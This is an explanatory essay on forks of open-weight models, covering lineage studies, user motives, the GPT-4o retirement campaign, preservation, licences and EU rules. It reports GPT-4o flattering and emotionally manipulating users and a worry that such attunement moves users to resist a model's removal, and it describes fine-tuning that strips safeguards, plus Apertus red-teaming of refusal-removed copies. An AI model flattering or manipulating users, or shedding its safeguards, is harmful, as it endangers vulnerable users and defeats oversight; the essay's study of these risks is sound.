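Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can state which model it came from and how they altered it. Researchers use these entries to build family trees that link each derivative to its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) does this for all 1.86 million models that were public on the site at the time.

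One of their trees starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Of the 18 made directly from Granite 3.1, 13 are quantized copies, compressed to fit on cheaper hardware. The other five are fine-tunes, and all the later generations descend from two of them.

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with the 2,556,240 models on the site on 3 February 2026. Its network contains the following derivatives.

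| Kind of derivative | Number | What people commonly make it for |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | To add a skill, style or manner cheaply |
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | To add a skill, style or manner by changing the main weights |
| Quantized copy | 124,908 | To run the same model on cheaper hardware |
| Merge | 14,455 | To combine several models |

These figures and the number of base models add up to slightly more than the network's total, presumably because some models fit more than one description. Quantized copies make up about a fifth of the derivatives. The rest could in principle have been made to change a model's behaviour, but many surely had other purposes. For example, a fine-tune might sort customers' emails, and an adapter might teach an image model to draw in the style of a particular cartoon. Despite the paper's title, the data also covers models for images and other media.

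Even compressing a model can change its behaviour, as when refusals returned in a quantized copy of R1 1776. Sorting forks by purpose would require reading their descriptions or, better, putting the same questions to each fork and its parent. Neither study did this, so they don't show how many forks were made to change a model's values.

### What changes down the tree

Laufer and colleagues measured how much related models resemble each other, using each model's descriptive entries, such as its task, language and licence. They counted the words in these entries, gave more weight to rare words, and compared the results for pairs of models. Related models were much more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were more alike than distant ones. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people who fine-tune models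 tend to change the same things.

None of this measures behaviour, so a frank writing tutor and a flattering one could have identical entries if both are English text models with the same licence. Training software can also fill in parts of the description automatically, which may explain some of the resemblance.

The licence often changes too. In 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the two models listed different licences. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences, such as Google's for Gemma and Meta's for Llama, to permissive ones. Google's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative of Gemma to include the original agreement, but forks that changed from this licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition. Laufer and colleagues interpret this as developers preferring openness more strongly than they fear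 enforcement, though carelessness could produce the same pattern. Either way, a newspaper that chooses a fork by its licence label might unknowingly break the original model's terms.

Forks also have less documentation. The model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long for a parent as for its child. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Often the card lists only training settings, so readers can't tell whether the fork's maker meant to change the opinions the model expresses.

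Fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parent models, and most of the changes are towards English. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that forks will serve neglected languages. However, the language entries are better evidence of what makers intended than of what their models can do, since a fork that lists only English may still write decent Polish.

### What users mean by control

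To learn people's reasons, one has to ask them or read what they write to each other. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and read the most discussed threads on the relevant topics. They report a sample of 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. One researcher did all the coding, though the team discussed it regularly.

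Much of what members wanted was a model that stays the same and keeps their data at home. One complained that unannounced updates to a company's API had broken their work. Another used language models in therapy and had to run them locally to protect patients' privacy. Cost also mattered. One member calculated that a job costing $20 in electricity at home would have cost $400 through the cheapest API. A person can get all of this by downloading a model and running it unchanged, without making a fork.

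Members also wanted models that refuse less. They called the safety filters of commercial models paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Many used "uncensored" fine-tunes, for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play. These forks change a model's values by removing a company's limits, so that each user can decide what is acceptable. A charity that wants its tutor to be frank but kind instead needs a standard that several people have agreed on.

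The forum's members disagreed about how open a release has to be, much as people did over the Open Source Initiative's definition. But some judged releases by what they could do with them at home, and valued the weights because they could use them immediately.

Community members sometimes worked together on forks. After one member published WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tune made with a new training method, others donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. The project shows that volunteers can pool resources for a fork they find useful. They joined because the method looked promising, and they didn't first have to agree on how a model should treat people.

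Such collaboration seems to be rare on Hugging Face itself. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, examined 1,122,334 models and found that only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes. People also discuss models on Reddit and Discord, so this figure understates how much they talk. Most models fell out of use quickly, though a few kept a lasting community. Some groups of users moved together from one model to the next. A community that leaves for a new model every few months will find it hard to write and maintain rules for any of them.

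### What guides the people who make forks

People who make forks may see them differently from people who use them. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who independently adapt models and publish the results. All of them made image models, and 17 had other full-time jobs.

One participant, a computer science student, forked the popular image model Stable Diffusion XL because when he asked it for a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress, it produced a Japanese kimono or something unrelated. He collected pictures of hanbok, labelled them by hand and trained the model on them. This is close to what advocates of community forks have in mind. He needed nobody's permission to do it, but he also decided alone which pictures represented Korean dress.

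Most participants worried about harm, and 12 wanted the sites that host models to ban any that could cause serious harm. But seven had reservations about strict rules. They could not be sure what the original model had learned, or control what users would do with the fork. One participant distinguished his own duty to build a model safely from the users' responsibility for what they did with it. Another wanted to avoid passing on other people's mistakes, so he tried several models with test prompts before choosing one to build on.

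Without clear guidance, participants relied on their own judgement, feedback from their audience and the norms of their communities, including private Discord groups. Kang and colleagues conclude that these norms shape creators' sense of responsibility more than formal policies do. That sense of responsibility therefore depends a good deal on who belongs to the group. Members of a Discord server for makers of anime characters may have firm views about copying another member's style but none about how the pictures portray women. Two participants objected that training images on these sites often exaggerate women's bodies. Another said that "ethics are boring", because audiences want offensive pictures and creators want attention.

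Nineteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, and people who adapt language models may think differently. In the pilot interviews, participants tended to give respectable answers about responsible development. The researchers changed their questions to reduce this bias, but some of it may remain.

### Finding a missing parent

Hugging Face's family trees leave out many relationships because they depend on what uploaders choose to record. Wei and colleagues looked in several fields of each model's entry and still found a usable relationship for fewer than a third of the models. Many of the rest may be original, but it is hard to tell. Developers also leave out links between their own models. For example, the link between Qwen2 and Qwen3 may not be recorded, and Laufer and colleagues had to treat different sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families.

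The weights can supply some of what the records lack. If two models have very similar weights, one probably descends from the other or both descend from a third. Similarity alone doesn't show which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, found a way to tell by bringing in a third relative, which they call a witness. To test whether model A is the parent of model B, they calculate how far each weight would have to move to turn A into B, and to turn A into the witness W. They then measure how closely the two sets of changes point in the same direction:

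overlap at A = (B − A) · (W − A) ÷ (|B − A| × |W − A|)

The dot stands for multiplying the matching changes and adding up the results, and the bars stand for the total size of each set of changes. The overlap is 1 if both sets point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a model has only two weights, both 0, and one fork moves the first weight to 1 while another moves the second weight to 1. The directions from the parent to the two forks are at right angles, so their overlap is 0. The directions from the first fork to the parent and to the other fork are 45 degrees apart, so their overlap is 0.71. The model with the lower overlap is therefore the likely parent. Real forks behave in much the same way, because models trained on different material usually move in unrelated directions. Li and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the fork.

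In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases with one witness. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the original model in all 16 families. The whole test took about eight hours on one chip, so a university or newspaper could afford to run it.

The method has to start with models already known to be related, and it needs at least one extra relative. Other techniques can establish that models are related by comparing their answers. One recognised 146 of 160 true descendants in Li and colleagues' collection, with one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. Li and colleagues took the "correct" parents from Hugging Face's records, so errors there affect the score. They have not shown that the method can reconstruct a complicated family or work when someone has altered the weights to hide a model's origin.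 It can recognise a merged model as a descendant of the family's original model, but it can't identify which models were merged.

Comparing weights also misses any influence that passed through training data, such as Qwen's on SmolLM3.

### Many forks, few starting points

Downloads are one measure of whose models people rely on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one per user per day. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply. Among models created in the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads, American developers had 15.8%, and people with no listed affiliation had 33.8%.

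Lmstudio-community, an online group named after a program for running models at home, was the most downloaded publisher of that year's models, with 16.4% of downloads, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, repackage or adapt other people's work and sit between the makers of base models and their users. Counting downloads by publisher can therefore make control look more dispersed than it is, because a quantized Llama still contains Meta's choices, whoever uploads it.

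Longpre and colleagues dealt with this by also crediting each derivative's downloads to the maker of its base model. The share of downloads credited to developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20% to over half. So the market for base models has become less concentrated, at least across all types of model. The figures include image models, where small groups have been especially active, so they may not describe chatbots.

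The family trees look more concentrated. In Wei and colleagues' network, most models have few derivatives or none, while a small number have a great many. The largest connected group contains 43.7% of all the models. That figure is not any one developer's share, because the group includes several popular bases, among them Qwen1.5-7B and the much older GPT-2.

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, found a similar pattern among models that handle both images and text. In biology, a founder effect is when a few early settlers can shape a whole later population. Three parent models account for 48.9% of the recorded fine-tunes in which both the parent and the resulting model are of this kind, though their dominance weakened as more models appeared. About 60% of the releases had no recorded parent, so the true share could be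 quite different.

Forks rarely become starting points themselves. Of the derivatives in Wei and colleagues' network, only about one in twenty had any recorded derivatives of its own. For these, Wei and colleagues calculated an index from what other developers did in the 90 days after the fork's release:

index = (X − Z) ÷ (X + Y + Z)

X is the number of new models built on the fork alone, Z the number built on its parent alone, and Y the number built on both. If X is 3, Z is 2 and Y is 1, the index is 0.17. The actual average was −0.53, and the most common result was close to −1, which means that developers kept building on the parent and ignored the fork. Forks of popular models tend to score low, because every other fork of the same parent counts against them. The index also doesn't measure how much people use a fork, and a frank writing tutor could help thousands of learners without anyone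 building on it.

The developers of popular base models still choose the pretraining text behind thousands of forks, and outsiders can examine that text less and less often. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

Relying on a few bases makes inspection more efficient, because studying one base can reveal something about all its forks. A researcher who finds a fault in a popular base could warn the people who built on it, if those people recorded which model they started from.

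## Do forks keep earlier versions available?

Developers can keep building on an open base model after its maker loses interest, because they have their own copies. Users of a closed model have no copies, so an old version stays available only as long as the company chooses to run it. In the case of GPT-4o, the company and some of its users disagreed about how long that should be.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

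OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that there was no transition period and that old conversations opened in the new model. After a day of complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users. He later said that if the company ever retired it, "we will give plenty of notice".

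On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. It also said that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o, such as its warmth and its help with creative work, into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

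The #keep4o movement, in its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), disputes the 0.1% figure, saying that OpenAI counted about 800 million people, most of whom used the free version and could not select GPT-4o. This is a fair objection to the percentage. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number of GPT-4o users at about 100,000 a day.

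The press release is less reliable on why the removal upset people. It cites a study by Huiqian Lai as establishing that the removal set off a "neurological" bereavement, but *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts in August 2025 and took no neurological measurements. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model and about 13% described depending on it for work. Wu's later collection has 61,846 posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are its most committed supporters, so neither study shows what other users of GPT-4o thought.

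Far more people asked for the service than for the weights. A petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). *Save GPT-4o*, which asked for the weights under a non-commercial research licence, had 472. Another petition for the weights had 1,234 the day after GPT-4o was retired (Damore, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, 2026). The first petition had been running since April 2025, which explains some of the gap, but most people who want a chatbot back also have little use for weights that are too large to run on their computers.

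The demands became more modest over time. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence, or at least to promise not to delete it. It argued that OpenAI's safety report had rated the model a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. The same report rated its persuasiveness a medium risk, which is closer to what the model's critics worry about. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked only whether the company keeps or deletes retired weights. By October OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests, according to 量子位.

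### What remains in the API

Software developers could still pay to use GPT-4o after February 2026, but not the version that ChatGPT users knew. That version had been available to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest until OpenAI removed it on 17 February. In March 2025, OpenAI had said that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, which is a version that does not change, but Wu reports that it never did. The newest snapshot left was therefore from November 2024.

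OpenAI is also retiring the GPT-4o snapshots. The launch snapshot stopped on 23 October 2026, and the last two are scheduled to end on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed that date in early December. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that date.

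Customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o stop working on the same day. They are forks of a sort, but they exist only on OpenAI's servers. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the campaign's posts into categories. The model's only snapshot is on the same list, so other researchers will soon be unable to use it to repeat the sorting.

Requests to a retired model do not always return an error. From December 2026 Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). If a charity had pinned its tutor to one of these models, the tutor would still work, but a different model would mark the essays. Governments can also cut off access. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for some weeks on national security grounds.

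### Rebuilding a voice

Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o for themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people setting up their own version through the API and using GPT-4o to train it. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* promised guides to two "builds" on open models, a beginners' one with seven billion weights and a larger one based on DeepSeek-V3.

Any version of GPT-4o that still calls the API is running OpenAI's model and will stop working when the API does. A version built on an open model will keep working, but it is a different model imitating GPT-4o's style. Whoever builds it can describe that style in a system prompt or fine-tune the model on saved conversations. Someone with 2,000 saved chats about grief and fiction could probably train it to answer similar messages with the same warmth and emoji, but its answers to a question about a tax form would still reflect the training it got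 from the open model's developer.

Saved chats also contain very little information about the weights that produced them. GPT-4o calculated a probability for each possible next word, but the transcript records only the word it used. Suppose a user said that she had stopped taking her medicine, and GPT-4o would have urged her to call a doctor seven times in ten and praised her courage the other three. A saved chat would contain only one of those replies. A vast number of different sets of weights could have produced the same reply, and they would produce different replies to the next user.

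An imitation of GPT-4o could also reproduce its jokes but not how it responds in a crisis, which could make the imitation better or worse than the original. Similarly, the small models trained on R1's answers picked up few of its refusals.

For some people, a good imitation may be enough. Lai cites a study of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Users who thought of their companion as a personality tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead.

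A build's makers could test how closely it matches GPT-4o by sending the same 500 messages to both models and asking former users to tell the replies apart. After 14 January, only people who saved GPT-4o's replies in advance will be able to do this, and they would be comparing the build with a 2024 snapshot rather than the version the July coalition asked for.

### What a working copy needs

TecAdmin recommends running an open model on one's own server because it "never gets retired". No company can switch the model off, but it can still stop working or start working differently. Someone who wants the same assistant in ten years needs everything in this table.

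| Item | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Produce the answers | The model is gone |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered pieces the model was trained on | The model receives the wrong numbers and writes nonsense |
| Chat template | Marks where each speaker's turn starts and ends | The model may ramble, or write the user's next message itself |
| System prompt | Sets the role, tone and rules | The same weights behave differently |
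| Inference software | Runs the calculations and controls how randomly the model picks words | Newer programs may not load the model |
| Hardware | Holds the weights in memory | The model is a file that nobody can run |
| Licence | Permits use and copying | Owners of copies may be unable to share them lawfully |
| Host | Stores the files where others can find them | Copies sit on private disks that few people know about |

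All this is manageable for the charity's tutor, which runs on one chip. Besides the model's files, the charity should save the system prompt, the exact version of the software, and the tutor's replies to a few dozen essays. After reinstalling the old version, the charity can give it the same essays, with the randomness turned off, and compare the replies. They should be nearly identical, but may not match word for word, because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round the results slightly differently.

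GPT-4o would be much harder to maintain. OpenAI has not published its size, but *Open Source GPT-4o* guesses at 200 to 500 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up between 400 gigabytes and one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external disk. Running the model would take at least 5 to 13 H100 chips just to hold the weights, which would cost roughly $88,000 to $228,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. Split among the 1,234 people who had signed that petition by mid-February, this is $71 to $185 each, before paying anyone to maintain the system. A users' cooperative could conceivably afford that, if the guess about the size is right and OpenAI released the weights. In its press release, the campaign asks for text-only weights, which would not restore the voice or the ability to process images.

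### Checking that a copy is unchanged

Anyone who downloads a model from a stranger can use a hash to check that the stranger hasn't altered it. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. The most common kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one.

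To use hashes for a model, someone has to act before it disappears:

1. While the original is still online, record the hash of every file, including the tokenizer and the chat template. Hugging Face displays the hashes of large files.
2. Store the list with someone independent of whoever keeps the copy, such as a university library.
3. After downloading the copy, calculate its hashes and compare them with the list.

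People tend to skip the second step, and then the check proves very little. Someone who had trained propaganda into a copy could post the altered file with its own hash, and the two would match.

A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but it doesn't show whether they were any good. A different hash doesn't always mean tampering, since converting a model to another file format changes the hash even if every weight stays the same. Quantized copies never match the original, and that mismatch is a useful warning because compression can change behaviour.

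### What a fork preserves

A fork's weights are meant to differ from the original's, so unlike a mirror's, they won't match the original hash. After full fine-tuning, nobody can recover the original weights from the new ones without a record of the differences.

An adapter file usually doesn't contain the original weights at all, so the many adapters on Hugging Face are useless to anyone who cannot get the models they were made for. If someone has merged an adapter into the main weights and the adapter file also survives, one can recover the original by subtraction:

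W = W′ − BA

Here W′ is a merged table of weights and BA is the adapter's correction. Rounding may change the last digits, so the result would probably fail the hash test but behave almost exactly like the original.

Forks also help to preserve a model indirectly, because people who depend on the base model have a reason to keep copies of it and to make new software support it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that Runway published in 2022, had a great many forks by August 2024, when Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face. The licence allowed copying, and volunteers put the files back under another name, in what they label a mirror and say has no connection with Runway. Software that fetched the model from Runway's address still failed until someone updated the address in it.

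A Microsoft team withdrew WizardLM-2 even faster, taking down two language models within about a day of publishing them in April 2024. The team said it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the models uploaded copies, as the Apache 2.0 licence permitted. Microsoft had also announced that a version with 70 billion weights would follow within days, but never released it, so nobody could copy it.

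Both cases may make survival look more certain than it is. Thousands of people wanted these models, and only a few of them had to save the files. Choksi and colleagues found that most models on Hugging Face fall out of use quickly. If the maker of a little-used model for Javanese deleted it, probably nobody would have a copy. Such losses would probably go unreported, and there is no count of them.

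### Relying on one host

Nearly every fork mentioned so far is on Hugging Face, and so are many of the mirrors. According to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open.

Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep that promise, because people who run open models need chips and Nvidia sells most of them. But it also publishes its own models and competes with other chip-makers, and users could lose out in ways that a general promise of openness doesn't rule out. For example, Nvidia could keep the site open but promote its own models in search results, charge for large downloads, or stop storing models that few people use.

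The two withdrawals of 2024 happened while Hugging Face was independent, and in both cases the publisher removed the files, so a trustworthy owner would not have prevented either. To stay available, a model needs a copy that neither the publisher nor the main host can delete, preferably in another country. ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, already holds many of the same models. A university could also keep a small collection. If the hundred most-used base models averaged 100 gigabytes each, they would need 10 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. This archive would protect far more than a hundred models, because so many forks and adapters depend on a few bases.

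### When an old version does harm

All of this assumes that an old version is worth having, but critics of GPT-4o think it did harm. OpenAI admitted in August 2025, in a passage Willison quotes, that the model had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Families began to sue the company that month. 量子位 reports that seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. These allegations concern the same warmth that campaigners want to preserve.

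*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who sees the campaign itself as a warning sign, because a model that is very good at emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. The danger is real, but people would also protest if a company took away something that really helped them. The protest alone can't show whether the model helped its users or won them over through emotional attunement.

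The campaign's own evidence is also inconclusive. In its survey of 604 people, 47% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said their therapist took a positive view of it, and none reported a negative one. However, people who felt harmed by GPT-4o had little reason to take part in a survey run by the campaign. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising with a friendly chatbot, and that some users would grieve for it as they would for a friend. A sudden withdrawal can therefore hurt the people critics want to protect, which is a stronger argument for long notice than for keeping the model indefinitely.

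A company that discovers a fault in a closed model can act on it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering update of April 2025 within days. If the update's weights had been public, people who enjoyed the flattery could still be running it, and no one could make them stop. Even a coalition that favours open weights, and includes Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledges in a joint letter that developers lose control of weights once they release them, according to AskFuzz's *Microsoft, Nvidia Urge US Support for Open AI Models*. WizardLM-2 is a small example. The models were withdrawn because nobody had finished checking them, but copies survived.

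### Keeping the weights in private

A company can stop serving a model without deleting it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes OpenAI as saying that it generally retires models two generations back because this "frees up compute" for newer ones. That is a sound reason to stop running a model, but not to delete its file, which uses no computing power while idle.

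In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. 量子位 adds that before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records the answers. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but let paying users keep using it.

The promise covers storage. Continued access, which Opus 3 received, is a separate decision. Like OpenAI, Anthropic sets retirement dates for models on its API, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is provisionally due to be retired on 30 November 2026. Stored weights are little help to a user who has lost a writing partner, but the company could use them to bring the model back, let researchers study what went wrong with it, or publish it later if the risks turn out to be small. The company could also refuse to do any of these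 things, which makes private storage safer than publication if the old model was harmful, but less useful to a community that wants to decide for itself.

Outsiders also have to take the company's word that the weights still exist. Hashes could help a little. If a company published a model's hash when retiring it, anyone could later confirm that a released file was the original. To check that the company still had the file, an auditor could visit once, choose some secret random numbers, add each one to the start of the file and record the hash of the result. Each year the auditor would reveal one number and ask for the matching hash, which the company could calculate only if it still had the weights.

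The promise also holds only while Anthropic exists. A company that goes bankrupt may sell its weights or lose them, and users would have no say. Anthropic could deposit a sealed copy at a national library with written conditions for opening it, but someone would still have to decide whether the model was fit to release.

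## Who may fork a model, and what harm can a fork do?

Publishers of open models decide who may use them and for what, and set this out in a licence, usually on the day they release the weights. A library that held a sealed copy of an old model would have to make the same decision.

### What a licence can control

Many open models are released under MIT or Apache 2.0, two licences written for ordinary software. Both let anyone run, change, sell and pass on the weights. MIT requires only that people who pass on copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed, and it grants permission to use any patents the contributors hold on the work. DeepSeek published R1 under MIT, so Perplexity could make its fork, R1 1776, without asking permission.

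Other publishers restrict uses or users, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does both. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Everyone else must avoid the uses Meta forbids and put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they distribute after training it from Llama or on Llama's answers. The charity could still fork Llama for its writing tutor, but Meta's rules would also apply to anyone who then copied the tutor.

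Once copies exist, a publisher can sue a company that breaks the terms, or ask Hugging Face to take down an unlawful copy, but it can't see what people do with the weights on their own computers or delete them. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. If it doesn't, the licence may be only a contract, which binds the people who agreed to it but perhaps not someone who got the file from a third party. Forbidding fraud in a licence therefore mainly affects firms with lawyers and a reputation to protect, because a fraudster who is already breaking the criminal law is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

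Xu and colleagues released the weights of Apertus 1.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who downloads them from the project's Hugging Face page must first accept an acceptable-use policy, and the site records that they did. The same applies to the checkpoints from each stage of post-training. This arrangement also lets the consortium send updates to people who run the model.

The policy doesn't prevent forks, and the consortium doesn't want it to. Xu and colleagues say that someone who disagrees with a principle in the project's charter can see what to change and retrain the model. Apache 2.0 also lets anyone who has the weights publish a copy that others can download without accepting the policy. It is doubtful that the policy binds those users, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that their arrangements are legally sufficient.

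### When the EU treats a fork's maker as a provider

Someone who forks a model may have legal duties even if the licence imposes none. The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops such a model and puts it on the European market under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

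Someone who modifies another provider's model takes on these duties only in exceptional cases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the change must have used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The test measures computing in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 30 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

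operations = 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴

threshold = 2.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 9 × 10²³

A fork of this model would reach the threshold after 5 trillion tokens of further training. That would cost nearly $2 million at $2 per chip-hour and the speed Xu and colleagues reported.

When a fork has the same number of weights as the original, one can compare their token counts directly. The table does this for forks of several sizes, assuming that Perplexity's 40,000 answers averaged 5,000 tokens each and treating the continued pretraining of Apertus 1.5 as if an outsider had done it.

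| Fork | Tokens added | Tokens behind the original | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's tutor, from Apertus 1.5 8B | 9 million | 19 trillion | 0.00005% |
| R1 1776 | 200 million | 14.8 trillion | 0.001% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 13% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4 trillion | 15 trillion | 27% |

All four fall below a third, though the last would come close if one also counted its training on very long texts, which takes more computing per token. Adapters, merges, quantized copies and ordinary fine-tunes use so little computing that almost none of the forks on Hugging Face could reach the threshold.

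A fork's maker may not know how much computing the original took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if she can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations for most models, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". For the 30-billion-weight model, the threshold would drop 27-fold, from 9 × 10²³ to about 3.3 × 10²². A large fork can therefore come under the rules after less computing if the upstream developer keeps the original figure secret.

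Even above the threshold, the duties cover only the modification, so the fork's maker would document what she changed and which new data she used. Providers are also exempt from some documentation duties if they release a model under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution, though they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A licence like Llama's, which excludes some companies, may not qualify.

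The one-third test comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's page still offers the 2025 text. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

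The Commission's test leaves small developers alone, as intended. But the amount of computing used to make a fork is a poor guide to how much the fork changes a model's behaviour. R1 1776 took very little computing, and a fork that removed every safeguard could take just as little.

Other European rules depend on what a system does. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans putting an AI system on the market without reasonable measures to stop it from producing child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A fork of an image model could break this rule however little computing the fork took. Mayer Brown also reports that duties for high-risk uses, including some in education, start on 2 December 2027. The charity will never be the provider of a general-purpose model under the one-third test, but these duties may well apply to it if its tutor starts to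 grade learners.

### Training the safeguards away

The kind of training that produced R1 1776 can also remove a model's refusals to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This is the basis of the strongest case against publishing the weights of very capable models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's, and can run the open model where nobody monitors its use. The developer can't recall the weights after releasing them. A company that serves a closed model can suspend an abuser's account or tighten a filter that failed.

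A publisher therefore has to predict what people will be able to do with a model for as long as copies exist. In three years, they may have better training methods or better software to connect the model to. If the prediction is wrong, the publisher can only warn people. Thousands of useful forks wouldn't prevent the damage from a harmful one, and the victims might be people who never chose to use an open model.

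Most people who want fewer refusals have ordinary reasons, as the users of uncensored forks on r/LocalLLaMA did. This is a good argument against treating every such fork as a threat, but it doesn't answer the objection that a few users could do great damage.

The Apertus team accepted the objection and changed how it tested its models. Xu and colleagues reasoned that since further training can remove a model's refusals, they had to find out how useful each model would be to a malicious person once its refusals were gone. They removed the refusals from copies of every release candidate and gave outside evaluators access to these copies. They also had people check by hand whether the models could help with weapons or child sexual abuse. A single risk that was both likely and serious could have blocked the release.

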